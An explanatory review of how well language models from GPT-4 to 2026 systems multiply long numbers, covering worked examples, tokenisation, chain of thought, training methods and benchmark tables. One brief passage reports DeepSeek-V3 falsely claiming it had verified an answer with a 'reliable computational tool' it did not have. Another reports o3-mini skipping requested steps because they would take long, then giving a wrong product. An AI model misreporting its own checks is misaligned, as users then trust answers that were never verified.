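# How accurately frontier language models multiply long numbers, from GPT-4 to o1 and later

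## What long multiplication asks of a language model, and how GPT-4 did (2023 to mid-2024)

Multi-digit multiplication is a common test of whether a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can carry out a long, exact calculation. Adding digits lengthens the task without changing the method, and a model can't rely on memory alone, since there are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of two five-digit numbers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, got about 4% of four-digit by four-digit products right when it answered immediately, without a calculator. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's o1 could multiply numbers of up to about nine digits, and later models have handled longer ones. People still disagree about whether the newer models follow the method reliably or just start to fail at greater lengths.

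### The school method

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024), a Microsoft Research study of GPT-4, gives 6438 × 9038 as an example of a problem the model got wrong. The school method multiplies 6438 by each digit of 9038, starting from the right with the 8. Eight eights are 64, so you write 4 and carry 6. Eight threes are 24, plus the carried 6 is 30, so you write 0 and carry 3. Eight fours are 32, plus 3 is 35, so you write 5 and carry 3. Eight sixes are 48, plus 3 is 51, so you write 51. The first partial product is 51,504. The other digits work the same way, except that each partial product shifts one place further to the left.

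| Digit of 9038 | Carries along the way | Partial product | After shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (units) | 6, 3, 3 | 51,504 | 51,504 |
| 3 (tens) | 2, 1, 1 | 19,314 | 193,140 |
| 0 (hundreds) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (thousands) | 7, 3, 3 | 57,942 | 57,942,000 |
| Sum | | | 58,186,644 |

GPT-4 answered 58,169,844, which is 16,800 too low, an error of less than 0.03%. The first three digits and the last two are correct, but the three between them are wrong.

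Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers require n² single-digit multiplications: 16 for 4-digit numbers, 81 for 9-digit numbers and 400 for 20-digit numbers. The carries and final additions also grow, so doubling the length of the numbers roughly quadruples the work. The usual score, exact-match accuracy, counts an answer as right only if every digit is correct.

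### Tokens, written working and tools

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that may hold one digit or several. GPT-4's tokens held up to three digits, grouped from the left, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024). The product 58186644 becomes 581, 866 and 44, and GPT-4's wrong answer has the first and last tokens right and the middle one wrong. Grouping from the left also splits 6438 into 643 and 8, so the place values in one number's tokens may not line up with those in another's. Adding commas to the numbers forces grouping from the right. On a set of addition problems, this raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%, so some of its trouble with arithmetic came from how the numbers were split into tokens.

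The order in which a model writes the digits matters too. Carries move from right to left, but a model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write the leading 5 of 58,186,644 before anything that the 5 depends on. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* by training small transformers, which have the same general design as GPT-4, to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. One network scored 89.8% when it wrote answers in the usual order and 99.3% when it wrote them in reverse, starting with the units digit.

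A model gives a direct answer when it writes the product with no working. With a chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before the answer, so it can read its partial results instead of holding them internally. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with 12 × 3, where a model answering directly writes 36 and one using a chain of thought writes 6 + 30 first. For five-digit numbers, the paper's compact version of the working took about seventy tokens.

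Many chatbots can also call a calculator or run code. A correct product is then weak evidence of the model's own arithmetic ability, so researchers switch these tools off when they want to measure arithmetic. Ball and colleagues also left them out because deciding when to call a tool, and which one, is itself a task that a model may do well or badly depending on the question's wording, so a calculator doesn't remove the unreliability. They left out chain-of-thought prompts as well, and asked for the answer as concisely as they could.

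### GPT-4's scores

The most quoted figures came from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), whose tests ran between January and May 2023. The multiplication test had 500 problems, worded like "What is 4 times 32?" GPT-4 got 59% of 3-by-3-digit products right, and ChatGPT (the older GPT-3.5) got 55%. According to *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (Tuncer, Dogan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored 4% on 4-by-4-digit products and 0% on 5-by-5. A prompt that described the school method in words and gave examples with answers but no working hardly helped.

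Two 2024 studies filled in whole grids of lengths. Qiu and colleagues asked "What's the answer of a*b?" 100 times for each combination from one digit to five. Ball and colleagues used 500 trials per combination from two digits to five. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed GPT-4 five examples first and compared direct answers with written working. (Yuntian Deng, the first author, went on to test o1 that autumn.)

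| Study | Form of the answer | 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 | 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues | direct | 59% | 4% | 0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | no working requested | 60% | 6% | 0% |
| Ball and colleagues | no working requested | 55.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | direct, after five examples | not tested | 4% | 0% |
| Deng and colleagues | written working, after five examples | not tested | 77% | 44% |

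The results for direct answers agree closely. With 100 trials, a score of 60% has a sampling error of nearly ten points either way, so the three figures for 3 by 3 are statistically indistinguishable. Small differences in design could have shifted the scores by more than the sampling error. Dziri's team sampled at a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of each token partly random and probably lowered the model's accuracy. Ball and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 in one sentence and 0.9 in another.

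Multiplying numbers of different lengths is a more informative test than multiplying numbers of equal length, because it separates the length of the numbers from the amount of work. GPT-4's accuracy followed the amount of work, counted in digit products. In Qiu's grid it scored 60% at 3 by 3, which takes nine digit products, and almost the same at 5 by 2, which takes ten (58% or 59%, depending on the order). It scored 82% or 74% at 4 by 2 (eight products), 29% or 25% at 4 by 3 (twelve), and 6% at 4 by 4 (sixteen). These combinations rank in the same order in Ball's grid. Length alone was not the obstacle, since GPT-4 multiplied five digits by one correctly at least 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell from nearly perfect at about six digit products to nearly zero at sixteen.

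Writing out the working let GPT-4 multiply longer numbers, but only up to a point. In the test by Deng and colleagues, it raised accuracy at four digits from 4% to 77%. With working, GPT-4 scored 44% at five digits, 3% at seven and 0% at nine. Dziri and colleagues found the same pattern with a wordier format, which spelled out every digit product, carry and partial product in full sentences. This format raised GPT-4's accuracy at most lengths, but the scores still fell to zero as the numbers grew.

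The working for a long multiplication grows quickly with the number of digits. In the compact notation that Deng and colleagues used to train smaller models, it took 46 tokens for four-digit numbers, 74 for five, 148 for seven and 246 for nine. That is about three tokens for every digit product, all of which have to be right.

### Order and spelling

GPT-4's accuracy sometimes depended on which number came first, even though 23 × 4567 and 4567 × 23 have the same product. Ball and colleagues found 80% accuracy when a four-digit number came before a two-digit number and 69% when the order was reversed, a gap far too large for chance with 500 trials each. For five-digit and two-digit numbers, accuracy was 48.4% with the longer number first and 40.6% with the shorter number first, also a significant difference. They found no significant difference at 3 by 2, 4 by 3 or 5 by 3 digits. Qiu's smaller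 grid shows a similar gap at 4 by 2 but none at 5 by 2, so the effect is probably real at some lengths but not reliable in general.

The way the numbers were written mattered more. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply the same random pairs of three-digit numbers written in four formats. It got 46% right in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Only the drop to 17% was statistically significant. For 285 × 796, GPT-4 gave the correct 226,860 in digits and in lowercase, but 226,620 in capitals and 226,960 in alternating capitals.

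Alternating capitals split the number words into unusual tokens, which may have made them hard for the model to read, so some errors may reflect a failure to read the numbers rather than to multiply them. But even with plain digits, Ball and colleagues found a score of 46%, below the 55% to 60% in the other studies on the same kind of problem. They concluded that an accuracy figure applies only to the exact wording and population of problems that produced it, and that the usual margins of error are too narrow because they don't account for this.

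### Why wrong answers looked nearly right

GPT-4's wrong answers were rarely far off. In an example from *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), it gave 1394 × 8618 as 12,014,052, when the correct product is 12,013,492. Tuncer and colleagues list six wrong GPT-4 products. All six have the correct first and last digits, and five have the last two digits right. One of the six is a product of two eight-digit numbers, a size GPT-4 had almost no chance of getting entirely right, and even there the first four digits and the last two were correct.

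The digits at either end of a product are much easier to get than those in the middle. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 6438 × 9038 must end in 4 (8 × 8 = 64). The last two digits depend only on the last two of each number (38 × 38 = 1,444, hence 44). Rounding usually gives the first digit. Here, 6,000 × 9,000 is 54 million, so the answer very likely starts with a 5. Dziri and colleagues measured how far some digits reduce the uncertainty about another, on a scale where 1 means they remove all of it. The last digits of the two numbers score 1.0 for the last digit of the product, and the leading digits score about 0.79 for the first.

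Rounding the factors is a shortcut to the first digit of a product, but it can fail. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, point out that the square of 31622776601683793319 begins with a 9 and the square of the next whole number begins with a 1, so in the worst case the first digit depends on the entire calculation. They studied the smaller open models Llama 2 and Mistral and think these models probably round internally, turning 592 × 392 into something like 600 × 400.

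The same models were bad at the last digit, even though it requires only a times table. On 5-by-5 products, the larger Llama 2 model gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. Giving the model all the earlier digits of the answer raised the last digit's probability to 0.43, although the last digit doesn't depend on them. GPT-4 did not share this weakness. Ball and colleagues, summarising Dziri's results, note that it almost always got the final two digits right on 4-by-4 problems. Because the digits GPT-4 got right were largely ones that can be found without long multiplication, a nearly right answer was weak evidence that it had carried out most of the method.

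### What people concluded at the time

Dziri and colleagues argued that models like GPT-4 multiply by matching pieces of the problem to calculations they have seen in training. Their main evidence came from GPT-3, which they trained further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers, up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written working, and when they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The extended run without working cost about $50,000.

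They then broke each problem into its sub-calculations and counted how often each had occurred in the training examples. Sub-calculations from correctly answered problems had occurred considerably more often than those from wrongly answered ones. On 4-by-2 products, a size for which the model had not been trained with written working, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps, so the model did not reach those answers by carrying out the written steps faithfully.

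That is good evidence about GPT-3 after narrow training, but weaker for GPT-4, because the counting requires knowing what the model was trained on, and outsiders didn't know that for GPT-4. The evidence is also correlational, and the paper says only that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the broader claim that October. In *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (2023), he wrote that however much data such models see, "they still don't truly understand multiplication." His example was MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It scored about 85% on five-digit multiplication and did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus argued that a pocket calculator scores 100% because it contains the algorithm, whereas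 MathGLM was generalising by similarity to its training examples and would never arrive at the algorithm that way. The decline with length fits his account, but it would also fit a system that had learned the method and made occasional mistakes. The argument over whether errors simply compound step by step came later.

Other evidence from the time suggests that GPT-4 had at least some grasp of long multiplication. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (August 2023), Bob Carpenter tried teaching it as one might teach a person, with the times table and a few worked examples that split each number into hundreds, tens and units. GPT-4 then multiplied 423 by 567 correctly, writing out all nine products and adding them in sequence to reach 239,841. It also got 2357 × 15 right. With two four-digit numbers it still split the problem up correctly and found the intermediate terms, but it made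 mistakes adding the sixteen of them together. Carpenter noted that these were only a handful of trials with one prompt, and the 77% accuracy that Deng and colleagues measured at four digits suggests that a better layout would have improved his results. Still, GPT-4 applied the decomposition to numbers that were not in his examples.

The strongest counterexample was a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has 117 million parameters. Deng and colleagues trained a separate copy for each number length, using 808,000 worked products each time. When the 9-by-9 model wrote out its steps, its test accuracy rounded to 100%. They then removed the written steps from its training a few at a time, after which it answered 9-by-9 problems directly with 99% accuracy, compared with 0% after ordinary training on questions and answers. So this kind of network can learn to multiply nine-digit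 numbers, but the form of the training data matters a great deal. However, each copy was tested only on the length it had trained on, while Dziri's GPT-3 had failed on numbers longer than those in its training.

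## Yuntian Deng's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, autumn 2024

GPT-4 multiplied much more accurately when it wrote out its working. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that write long working before every answer without being asked. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the aim was to teach the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". Users cannot see this working, and Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, lists hidden reasoning tokens among the main changes.

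An outside tester therefore can't tell whether the model used the school method or another one, or whether it got the answer wrong twice before correcting itself.

### Nine digits instead of four

Yuntian Deng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, posted his o1 results on X that autumn and summarised them in an 18 October interview for the university's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024). o1 struggled to multiply numbers with more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model, had struggled even with four-digit numbers. Deng called this a notable improvement but still a major flaw. His remarks apply to the early releases of o1, since the finished version was not out yet.

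Going from four digits to nine is a bigger step than it sounds, since it takes about five times as many digit products.

"Nine digits" also reduces many results to one number. Researchers usually plot tests over many lengths as an accuracy heatmap, a grid with the length of one number along each axis. Each cell shows the accuracy for one pair of lengths, and pairs of equal length lie on the diagonal. The region where a model succeeds is a square if the model fails whenever either number is too long. The region has a curved edge if difficulty depends on the amount of work, because 16 by 5 takes 80 digit products and should be about as hard as 9 by 9, which takes 81. GPT-4's grid had a curved edge.

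In the interview, Deng gave no accuracies for particular sizes, no separate figures for o1-preview and o1-mini, and no trial counts or prompt. "Struggles" could therefore mean 60% accuracy or 10%. The number of trials matters most near the limit of a model's ability. With 20 problems of a given size, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score anywhere from 30% to 70%, which could shift the apparent limit by a digit or more. GPT-4's scores had already shown that the prompt can also change the result.

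### Two other checks on o1

Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, also found a gap between the two models, at a length well inside o1's range. They gave several models the same ten 5-by-5 problems three times. o1 got all 30 answers right, while GPT-4o got two, even though it was asked for step-by-step solutions. Ten problems is a small sample, and a model that was right 75% of the time would still get all ten right in about one run in eighteen. But the gap between 30 and two is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

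Multiplication mistakes often came in the last step, when the model added the partial products. Two copies of GPT-4o that discussed each problem and checked each other's work got 14 out of 30. So checking helps, and o1 may do some of it in its hidden working, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that from the answers.

Longer working did not always help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got only four answers right across the three runs, while the company's ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, got 28. Zhang and Graf attributed this to "overthinking", meaning that R1 went over its intermediate steps so much that it lost track of what it needed for the answer. They also noted that the result is out of line with R1's earlier benchmark scores, so it may reflect their set-up more than the model.

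In the other, much more informal check, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI asked o1 to multiply by the "grade school" algorithm and show every step, including the carries. o1 usually multiplied five-digit numbers correctly but got every 6-by-6 problem wrong. GPT-4o could multiply two-digit numbers and sometimes three-digit ones. The reader tried only a few examples, and guessed that naming the algorithm had made the task harder.

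That guess is plausible, because a full record of the carries is long and any line could contain an error. o1 may also normally multiply in some other way, such as splitting numbers into larger chunks, and be worse at the method taught in school. In either case, a correct nine-digit product from o1 would not show that it could write out the school method at that length.

In the same discussion, the reader responded to a figure of 84.6% for o1 at 6 by 6 and a remark that its working grew "sublinearly", neither with a named source. If the remark is right, the number of tokens grew more slowly than the number of digits, while the number of digit products in the school method grows faster. The model would then have written fewer tokens per digit product as the numbers got longer. It might have written far more than it needed on short problems or skipped steps on long ones.

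### The student who can multiply nine-digit numbers

In the University of Waterloo interview, Deng said that a high school student who learns to multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten-digit ones, because the student understands the principle and isn't relying on memory. A language model trained on multiplication with up to nine digits typically can't do this. Deng therefore considers multiplication a useful test of reasoning, and he thinks o1's trouble with long numbers indicates that such models still have difficulty with new tasks. He also warned that good scores on hard benchmarks can tempt people to rely on these models for novel problems.

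The comparison is fair as far as the rule goes, and the extra work is modest, 100 digit products instead of 81.

Whether Deng's description fits o1 depends on what the model was trained on. It fits if the training data included many multiplications of numbers with up to nine digits and none with longer numbers. But if the data included very few with numbers longer than four or five digits, o1 was already going beyond its training data when it multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly, and the limit must have another cause. Deng said in the same interview that companies like OpenAI haven't fully disclosed their training methods or data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A student would also make mistakes when multiplying ten-digit numbers, so it matters a lot how suddenly o1's accuracy fell after nine digits.

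### Small models that learned to skip the working

Researchers know what small models were trained on because they write the training data themselves. The obvious comparison for o1 is the GPT-2 Small that Deng and colleagues had trained a few months earlier to multiply nine-digit numbers. They used implicit chain of thought, in which a model is shown the written steps during training but answers without them.

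Deng and colleagues first trained models to multiply without writing out the steps in 2023. They trained a "teacher" model to write out the steps, then trained a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's internal activity without writing anything. GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy on 4-digit by 4-digit multiplication but only 10% on 5 by 5. The larger GPT-2 Medium reached 96% on 5 by 5, compared with 2% when it trained on questions and answers alone.

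The 2024 method no longer uses a teacher model. In training, all numbers are written with their digits reversed, so 12 × 34 becomes 21 × 43. The model first learns to write out the working, 48 + 360, as 84 + 063, followed by the answer, 408, as 804. The next stage deletes the first token of the working, the 8, and training continues until the model can produce the answer without it. Later stages delete the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until no working is left. Each stage requires the model to do only a little more of the calculation internally.

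Training became unstable when it moved from one stage to the next. To steady it, Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters) each time they removed another token. They also removed a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, which gave the model a little early training on the next stage. Without either of these measures, or when they removed tokens twice as fast, the model did worse on seven-digit numbers.

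| Size | GPT-2 Small, ordinary training | Teacher and student (2023) | Gradual removal (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 by 5 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 7 by 7 | 0% | not tested | 95% |
| 9 by 9 | 0% | not tested | 99% |

The last column doesn't fall with length because each row is a separately trained copy of the model. At nine digits, the model was 11 times faster than one that wrote out its steps. At 11 by 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer learn to do every step without writing it out, but a version that wrote out some of the steps got over 70% of answers right. Deng and colleagues attributed the failure to the model's limited capacity. They also mention that another team got GPT-2 Small to 14 by 14 digits with a method designed only for arithmetic.

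GPT-2 Small could multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps, while o1 began to struggle at about that length even with long working. But GPT-2 Small had been trained on problems of exactly that length and could do nothing else, so its result doesn't show that o1 should have done as well. The small models also didn't take Deng's student test, which would have required the nine-digit model to multiply ten-digit numbers.

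### How a two-layer network stores digit products

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues, including Deng, examined how a model of this kind works internally. They trained a two-layer network from scratch on 80,800 problems multiplying two 4-digit numbers, the smallest case they could find in which gradual removal succeeded and ordinary training failed. The network got 100% of the test problems right with gradual removal. With ordinary training, both it and a larger twelve-layer network got about 1% or less.

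The explanation is easier to follow if the multiplication goes column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁, a₂ and b₀, b₁, b₂, and so on. The total for column k is then

tₖ = (the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For the hundreds digit of 6438 × 9038, the digit products are 4 × 8 = 32, 3 × 3 = 9 and 8 × 0 = 0. They add up to 41, and the carry of 5 from the tens column brings the total to 46, so 6 goes into the answer and 4 carries over. The total tₖ contains all the information about earlier columns that is needed to compute later ones.

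A transformer gathers information through attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. In the successful network, each first-layer head selected just two digits, one from each number, and stored information about their product at the current position in the text. For the hundreds digit above, the heads combined the 4 and the 8 at the position of the second number's units digit. At the position of its hundreds digit, one head combined the two 3s and another combined the 8 and the 0. When the network wrote the hundreds digit of the answer, second-layer heads retrieved these stored products, along with those that contributed to the carry.

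Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured how much each digit of the answer changed. They also tested whether a linear formula could recover the column totals from the network's internal activity. The successful network did far better than the ordinary one on both tests. In the ordinary network, the middle digits of the answer didn't change as they should when the earlier digits of the problem changed.

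The ordinary network first learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, then the hundreds digit, but never the four in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. Training it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference. GPT-4's wrong answers followed much the same pattern.

In the most informative experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the two-layer network and used no written steps, but added a second training goal. At each digit of the answer, the network also had to predict the column total. Accuracy rose to 99%, so the network could already represent a solution for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training failed to find it. They concede that the added goal is specific to multiplication.

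Bai and colleagues' claim that a bigger network doesn't help is weaker. GPT-2 Small got 29% at the same size with ordinary training, after earlier training on text and with ten times as many examples. They also cite the two-billion-parameter MathGLM, which reached 95%, although they treat this as a plateau. More data and larger models seem to improve the results of ordinary training, but very inefficiently.

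*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* treats the links between distant digits as inherent in multiplication. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), they come from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional table, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating the same local step. This is better evidence about multiplication than about o1, because a chatbot still receives its numbers as a line of tokens. The paper's view of chain of thought does apply to models like o1, since written working gives them more steps in which to calculate but solves only part of the problem because the numbers stay in a line.

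## Results for later reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Deng reportedly repeated his multiplication test on o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had just released, and found that it could multiply numbers of up to about 13 digits. In a University of Waterloo interview the previous October, he had put o1's limit at nine digits. Long multiplication of two 13-digit numbers takes 169 single-digit multiplications, about twice the 81 needed for two nine-digit numbers.

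In a February 2025 LessWrong discussion, *If we don’t build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win*, a reader quoted the claim that a model that fails to multiply numbers longer than 13 digits has no idea what a multiplication algorithm is. The newsletter under discussion jokingly called 14 digits the "new frontier". Neither the reader nor the newsletter gave accuracies or trial counts, so "13 digits" is as imprecise as "nine digits" was for o1.

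The reader then tried 13-digit numbers on o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, asking it to explain a multiplication algorithm and carry it out. At first, o3-mini replied that all the steps would take a long time, skipped them and got the product wrong. When the reader told it to follow the algorithm anyway, it got the product right. Another reader had also seen DeepSeek-R1 look for shortcuts. o3-mini's single success is weak evidence that a limit like 13 digits depends partly on how much of the working a model writes out.

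### Seven fixed products

S. Anand's *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test of 67 models on seven multiplication problems, with five tries at each. The easiest is 12 × 12 and the hardest is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the first round in May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got the first six right, up to seven digits by seven digits, and no model got the hardest right.

That last result is unusable because the expected answer was wrong. Anand computed it in JavaScript, a programming language whose ordinary numbers are exact only up to about 9 quadrillion (16 digits). The true 18-digit product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, which JavaScript rounds to 121,932,631,112,635,260. The test would therefore have marked a correct reply wrong, and some models may have given one in 2025.

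Anand corrected the answer in June 2026 and tested newer models. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got all 35 attempts right. Qwen 3.7 Plus missed one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed three. GPT-5.4 Mini and the preview versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash missed five each, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only 10 right. He didn't rerun the older models, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement on the nine-digit product is real.

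Even the perfect scores are limited evidence. Five tries at one product measure how consistently a model solves that product, but its accuracy on other nine-digit products may differ. The product 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 is also well known, so a model could have seen its answer in training. All seven problems use digits in a regular order, mostly counting upwards, so none resembles a random pair of numbers.

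To multiply 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, o3-mini used a sensible shortcut, rewriting the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766. It then wrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. The rest of the calculation was correct, so its answer was off by exactly 1,000 × 1,234,567. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that it had checked its answer with a "reliable computational tool", though it had no such tool.

### Arithmetic load

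Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a much larger test, published in April 2026. They generated 10,000 problems and gave each one to the models as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. They varied the number of digits and also how many of the digits were zeros, since a zero saves work. To put all the problems on one scale, they defined arithmetic load as

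C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers).

47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16, and 40 × 30 has a load of 4 × 2 = 8. For two n-digit numbers without zeros, the load is C = 2n × 2n = 4n², four times the number of digit products.

For each model and input format, Balter and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C)).

The curve crosses 50% at C = −β₀/β₁. For GPT-4o with typed numerals, β₀ is 7.41 and β₁ is −0.140, which gives a load of about 53. The table gives these loads as digit lengths, along with the accuracy each curve predicts for numbers without zeros, calculated from the published coefficients.

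| Model | Load at 50% | Digits in each number | 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 | 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 3.6 | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 4.1 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 4.2 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 4.3 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, where the original test stopped. Balter and colleagues extended the range to 400 for this model, and it began to make mistakes at about 360, equivalent to 9.5 digits. This is where accuracy first declines, so the load at which it falls to 50% must be higher. Their example at this load is 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Both numbers end in zero, so the problem reduces to multiplying two nine-digit numbers and adding two zeros to the end of the result.

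Gemini also used at least ten times as many tokens as any other model, and took over an hour for each input format while the others took minutes. Balter and colleagues report no reasoning settings for GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20, but these two probably did little or no reasoning before answering. Otherwise it is hard to explain why GPT-5.4 could barely multiply five-digit numbers when o1 had solved all 30 of Zhang and Graf's five-digit problems. Even the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did far better in Anand's test, missing only five of 35 problems, so it must have got at least ten of the fifteen attempts at six-, seven- and nine-digit products right. Qwen3-VL-235B, which finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, is the version without long reasoning. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore reflects how much working each model did as well as its ability.

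Settings may also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost five points in *LLM Mental Math* even though none of the seven products has a load above 324.

Load is a convenient but rough measure. A 5-by-2 product and a 4-by-3 product without zeros both have a load of 49, but the first takes ten digit products and the second takes twelve. GPT-4 got nearly 60% of the first kind right and under 30% of the second in Qiu's grid, so the number of digit products predicts accuracy better in this case. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that load ignores carries and doesn't always rank problems by the number of operations, but they found that more detailed counts predicted accuracy only slightly better.

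The input format mattered less than the load. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so most errors came from the calculation. GPT-5.4's 50% point was almost the same for numerals (68.6) and written-out number words (67.9), but it dropped to 60.6 when the words were in an image. Grok 4.20's 50% point dropped further, from 69.9 with typed numerals to 50.8 with words in an image.

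Balter and colleagues also tested which multiplication method two Qwen models favour. They gave each model a problem followed by the opening words of a method, and measured how probable the model rated those words. Both models gave the highest probability to splitting a number by place value, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. The column method and rounding were less probable, though only slightly so for the smaller model on typed problems. This is only weak evidence about how the models calculate, since a model can rate a method's opening words as probable without using that method.

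Training the two models on worked examples of one method at a time made them less accurate. In 432 comparisons for each model, the training turned a right answer into a wrong one 113 times for the smaller model and 117 times for the larger. It fixed a wrong answer once for the smaller model and four times for the larger. Training on the general format of worked solutions, with no particular method, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the results don't show that any of the three methods is bad.

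*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a coarser test from the same month that covers algebra as well as arithmetic, found a limit between these extremes. Leading models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits. Every model failed at 15 digits.

### Answers without working

Newer models are also much better at multiplying without written working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) turned reasoning off, showed each model ten solved examples and asked for immediate answers to 1,000 four-digit problems. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had scored 4% under similar conditions, with five examples instead of ten.

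Among the other models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.0%, Kimi K2.5 92.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8%, DeepSeek-V3.2 70.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. These figures make it more likely that GPT-5.4 wasn't reasoning in Balter's test, since its predicted 68% at four digits falls between the direct-answer scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

Baherwani and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a ranking, because they used the models through outside providers and couldn't control how each provider ran them. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 99.3% through a provider and 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

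Small models still multiply poorly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models of 0.8 to about 3 billion parameters, using bare prompts such as "12 × 34 =" and limiting answers to ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit multiplications right and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%, both well below GPT-4's 55% to 60% in 2023 and 2024.

Their wrong answers were often close, as GPT-4's had been. Qwen3.5-2B was off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, it was off by an even number 92.7% of the time, for example writing 3 or 7 instead of 5, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model is more reliable at tracking whether a digit is odd or even than at tracking the digit itself. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern in the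 tens column, so it isn't common to all language models.

### Twenty digits by twenty

In the newest test, run on 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026, *Sketchpad*) found that the best models showed no limit up to twenty digits, the longest length tested. Mohsenvand gave ten models 20 products at each of six lengths, from two digits to twenty. The prompt asked for the exact integer, and most models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. Mohsenvand fixed the scoring rule in advance. The table shows how many of the 20 products each model got right at the three longest lengths, leaving out the smallest model, which got none.

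| Model | 10 by 10 | 15 by 15 | 20 by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 | 6 | 7 |

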